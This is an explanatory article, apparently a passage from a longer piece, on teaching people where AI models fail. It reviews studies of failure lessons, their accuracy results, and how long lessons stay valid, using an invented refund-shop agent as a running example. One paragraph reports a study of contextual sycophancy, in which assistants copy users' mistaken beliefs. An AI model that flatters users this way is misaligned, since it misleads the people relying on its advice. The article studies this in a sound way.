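| Proposed repair | The exchange-rate tool rejects any request without a date |
| Test of success | At most 1 of 40 new foreign-currency refunds repeats the mistake, including refunds in currencies missing from the first tests. Dollar purchases, same-day returns and questions about current prices still work. The failure rate on 200 ordinary refunds rises by no more than 5 percentage points. |

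## Teaching users where a model fails

Until the refund shop's developers repair the exchange-rate tool, the only lesson the staff need from the failure report is to take over any refund request in which the customer paid in a foreign currency.

Stringham and colleagues divide producing such lessons into four stages. First, the developers run the model on a set of questions and separate its wrong answers from its right ones. A program then describes the failures in words. Next, the developers turn each description into a guideline, such as "do not use the agent for foreign-currency refunds", and teach it with practice questions. Finally, they measure whether the teaching helped.

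Mozannar and colleagues were the first to carry out all four stages. Their lessons are based on the regions that IntegrAI finds, and a lesson can also recommend using the model where people rely on it too little. Participants begin with a few practice examples and a card of general facts, including the model's overall accuracy. Each lesson starts with one example from a region. Participants answer it with the model's answer in view, then learn whether each answer was right. They then read a description of the region, a recommendation to use or ignore the model there, and the accuracy of people and the model. They can also look through more examples. At the end, participants repeat the lessons whose example they got wrong.

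### Success with images but not with a language model

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, people used help from an image model to decide whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. In the second, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and could see GPT-3.5-turbo's answer with a one-sentence explanation. The table shows the average accuracy in each condition. A "recommendation" is a note shown during the task that advises using or ignoring the model.

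| Condition | Traffic lights | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with model, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with model, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Recommendations without lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correcting for multiple tests). The untaught group had also received the card, so general facts about the model don't explain the difference. Practice might explain part of it, since another group that practised on examples from Domino's slices, with feedback but no descriptions, reached 80.4%. The group given lessons scored only 2.2 points higher than that, which could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that the descriptions themselves helped.

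On MMLU, the lessons made no measurable difference. With groups of this size, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 4. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model had far more knowledge than the participants, so they had little to gain from ignoring it. GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations also sometimes showed uncertainty, for example with a remark that a question did not specify which president. Participants could use such remarks as a warning without any lessons.

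Recommendations during the task were no substitute for lessons. On MMLU, people who received only recommendations scored 5 points lower than people who received neither, although this difference too could be due to chance. They also took 6 seconds longer per question.

### Were there any patterns to teach?

Stringham and colleagues looked for other explanations of the MMLU result. The model's errors might not have followed any pattern worth teaching, IntegrAI might have described the patterns badly, or accuracy might have been the wrong measure.

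The first explanation is wrong, at least for the data examined. GPT-3.5-turbo's error ratio reached the 0.5 threshold in every mathematics subject of MMLU and in two health subjects. Those two subjects covered 36.7% of the health errors. The MathCAMPS problems also had five teachable patterns for GPT-3.5-turbo, covering 37.6% of its errors, and one for GPT-4o, covering 11.2%.

These counts exclude one skill with 0% accuracy, because its extreme error ratio would have distorted the comparison. Someone should read a few of the model's answers on that skill before teaching users about it, since a score of exactly 0% can also mean that the checker rejects every answer, even correct ones. If the failures are real, this would be the easiest lesson to teach.

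The second explanation remains plausible, since IntegrAI's descriptions matched the known patterns only moderately well when Stringham and colleagues tested them. But even good descriptions might not have raised accuracy, because a person who knows that the model will probably fail still has to find the right answer. The researchers therefore proposed measuring whether people can anticipate a failure, without asking them to answer the question.

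### Can people anticipate failures?

To test this, they taught 20 people the same descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues had used for MMLU. Before and after the training, each participant chose "use the model", "don't use it" or "uncertain" for each of 20 questions. Eighteen of the 20 participants scored higher after the training. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009) and large compared with the variation between participants (Cohen's d = 0.88, where 0.8 usually counts as large).

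The results varied widely by subject. The table shows some of the largest changes.

| Questions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Matching none of the lessons | 0% | 63% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Scores fell in four subjects, anatomy and the last three in the table. None of the descriptions mentions these subjects, and participants seem to have applied lessons that did not fit. One lesson, for example, was to use the model for questions related to sociology. Participants may have counted moral scenarios as sociology, because the number of times they expected the model to fail on moral scenarios dropped from 16 to 3. Some may also have applied a warning about quantitative calculations to questions on statistics and machine learning.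 The wording of the descriptions may be as much at fault as the participants, since "related to sociology" could reasonably include moral scenarios.

The overall improvement is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if it followed the lessons. A participant who had perfectly learned a false lesson would have received full marks. The test shows that people can learn and apply the lessons, but it doesn't show directly that they can predict the model's real mistakes.

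Five of the 20 questions matched none of the lessons, and the correct choice for these appears to have been "uncertain". Accuracy on them rose from 0% before the training, when participants had no lessons to compare them with, to 63% afterwards. Because they made up a quarter of the test, that rise adds about 16 points to the average score. The total gain was 11 points for participants with graduate training in computer science and 20 for the others, so most of it probably came from these five questions. They test whether participants can recognise that no lesson applies, which is useful but is a different skill from anticipating a failure.

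The design has other weaknesses. Participants saw the same questions before and after the training, so some may have changed their answers because they had more time to think. The study had no untaught group to measure this effect. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends after a pilot with six online workers produced careless answers and misunderstandings. Less motivated users might learn less, although it is encouraging that people without graduate training gained more.

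*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared students who had attended a workshop on using AI with students who had not. Those who attended accepted 51.5% of the vague prompts that the researchers suggested, compared with 79.2% for the others. When they did accept one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9%. Including an untaught group makes it much more likely that the teaching caused the difference. But the workshop covered general habits, so its success doesn't show that lists of specific failures work.

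### Knowing about a failure without having a better answer

Ignoring a model improves accuracy only if the person does better than the model on the same questions. A description with error ratio e covers questions that the model gets right with a frequency of 1 / (1 + e). If h is the person's own accuracy on them, ignoring the model helps when

h > 1 / (1 + e)

At the threshold of 0.5, the model is still right on 67% of the questions. The MMLU participants averaged 52.8% without help. If they were equally accurate on these questions, following a true warning and ignoring the model would have lowered their accuracy by about 14 points. Ignoring the model would have helped only at an error ratio above 0.89. Choosing failures by error ratio alone doesn't account for this, but IntegrAI does, by comparing people's answers with the model's before it makes a recommendation.

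The refund staff are in a better position because the agent gets only 45% of new foreign-currency refunds right, while a trained employee with the policy and a table of exchange rates will do much better.

Showing people the model's reasoning helps only partly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Explanations written by a language model worked best and raised people's accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 60% for the model alone. But when the model was wrong, people with these explanations found the right answer only 47.5% of the time. Some probably didn't notice the mistake, while others may have noticed it but been unable to correct it, and this figure doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

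A lesson therefore needs to include something the user can do, such as checking a source, using a calculator or asking a colleague. A second AI model is a less reliable check than it seems. Elorian, an AI company, built a benchmark of everyday visual questions with Scale AI and presents examples in *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). In one example, the question is whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered no on each of three attempts. Elorian may have chosen the examples for effect, so they don't show how common shared errors are. But a user who asked all three models, or one of them repeatedly, would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

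Users can sometimes avoid a failure by changing how they ask. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied how AI assistants tend to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. Sixty people ranked items in survival tasks, first alone and then with an assistant, both before and after training in how to write prompts. The training was either general or focused on this tendency. It improved the assistant's advice by making it less likely to copy the user's incorrect ranking, but users' errors still influenced the advice.

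### How long a lesson lasts

A lesson about one model may not hold for the next. In their work on ProbeLLM, the search program for single questions, Huang and colleagues compared several generations of models on questions based on four benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Release | Failure rate in the search | Groups of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 63% | 10 |
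| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 29% | 5 |

The remaining groups also became narrower. A warning about hyperfine splitting, the physical chemistry topic that still caused trouble for GPT-5.2, is useful to almost no one but a few specialists. Teaching general users therefore gets harder as models improve, because each lesson prevents fewer of their errors.

The number of groups fell mostly because there were fewer failures, so the decline doesn't mean that the remaining errors follow fewer patterns. With 100 questions per benchmark, GPT-3.5-turbo produced about 300 failures and GPT-5.2 about 116, or 5.3 and 4.3 groups per 100 failures. In a family of small models from Mistral, the failure rate fell from 81% to 57% between 2023 and 2025, but the number of groups stayed between 16 and 20. Huang and colleagues also found weaknesses that persisted across versions.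 Some lessons will therefore still hold after an update, but users can't tell which ones without a new test.

ProbeAgent's results suggest that lessons about one agent are more likely to carry over to a closely related agent than to others, though many may not carry over even then. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of agents that differed only in model version or supporting software. Four of these nine pairs (44%) shared at least one failure mode, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs (14%).

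This comparison provides little evidence about change over time. Three of the nine pairs consist of variants of GPT-5.6, and the other six combine Claude Sonnet 5 with different software. All nine pairs started from the same four tasks, which makes common failures easier to find, and the same few agents appear in several pairs. When the researchers counted only completed runs for the six software pairs, one of the two matches disappeared. A company that changes its agent's software should therefore retest its lessons even if the model stays the same.

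### What the best models still get wrong

Current models still fail on some simple tasks, but so rarely that it is difficult to write a lesson about the failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers wrote the questions in families of four close variants, each based on a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. The failure rates are therefore higher than they would be for ordinary questions.

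The five best of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated attempts and the variants in a family of questions, the average fell to 85.8%. A user who sees one correct answer may therefore be too confident about the model's answer to a similar question.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. "Questions about pictures" therefore has high coverage, and users know before they ask whether it applies. But the best models get most of these questions right too, so a general warning would make people give up much correct help. A more practical lesson is "Count the objects in a picture yourself if the number matters." Users can do this smaller task in seconds, and they need to do it only when a mistake would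 matter. Before teaching this lesson, developers would still need to measure how often their own model miscounts objects in users' pictures.

### Writing a lesson for users

A lesson has to name a condition that users can recognise before they see the answer, such as "the customer paid in a foreign currency", which is visible on the order.

This requirement excludes some serious failures from the lessons, such as refunds to another customer's card. Nobody knows in advance which request will trigger that error, so a lesson could only tell staff to check the card number every time. Developers should instead make the payment software compare the refund card number with the customer's.

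The list should also be short, because users have to remember it while they work. Mozannar and colleagues taught seven regions for MMLU, and Stringham and colleagues argue that five patterns demand more of users than one. Neither study varied the number of lessons, so there is no measured limit. The shop can start with the most harmful failure that staff can recognise, and add another only if doing so prevents enough errors to justify the extra effort.

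| Part of the lesson | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| When it applies | The customer paid in a currency other than dollars. |
| What to do | Calculate the refund yourself, using the exchange rate from the day of purchase. |
| Reason | The agent gets about half of these refunds wrong. |
| When it does not apply | The customer lives abroad but paid in dollars. |
| Valid for | Version 12 of the instructions and version 2.3 of the exchange-rate tool |
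| Test again | After any change to the model, the instructions or the tool, and by 30 June at the latest |

The fourth row addresses the problem with moral scenarios and sociology, where people applied a description to a neighbouring subject it didn't cover. The practice questions should include such near misses, as well as requests to which no lesson applies. The lesson leaves out the exception for same-day returns, which the agent handled correctly in ten test runs. Including it would save the staff a little work, but they would have another condition to remember.

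The last row matters because an outdated lesson wastes staff time. In 100,000 conversations, about 200 involve a foreign-currency refund. Before the repair, staff who take over all of them prevent about 110 errors and handle about 90 refunds the agent would have got right. If the repaired agent fails on only 3 in 40, the same work prevents about 15 errors, and the agent would have got the other 185 right. The shop could rerun the 40 test requests after each change to find out when to withdraw the lesson.
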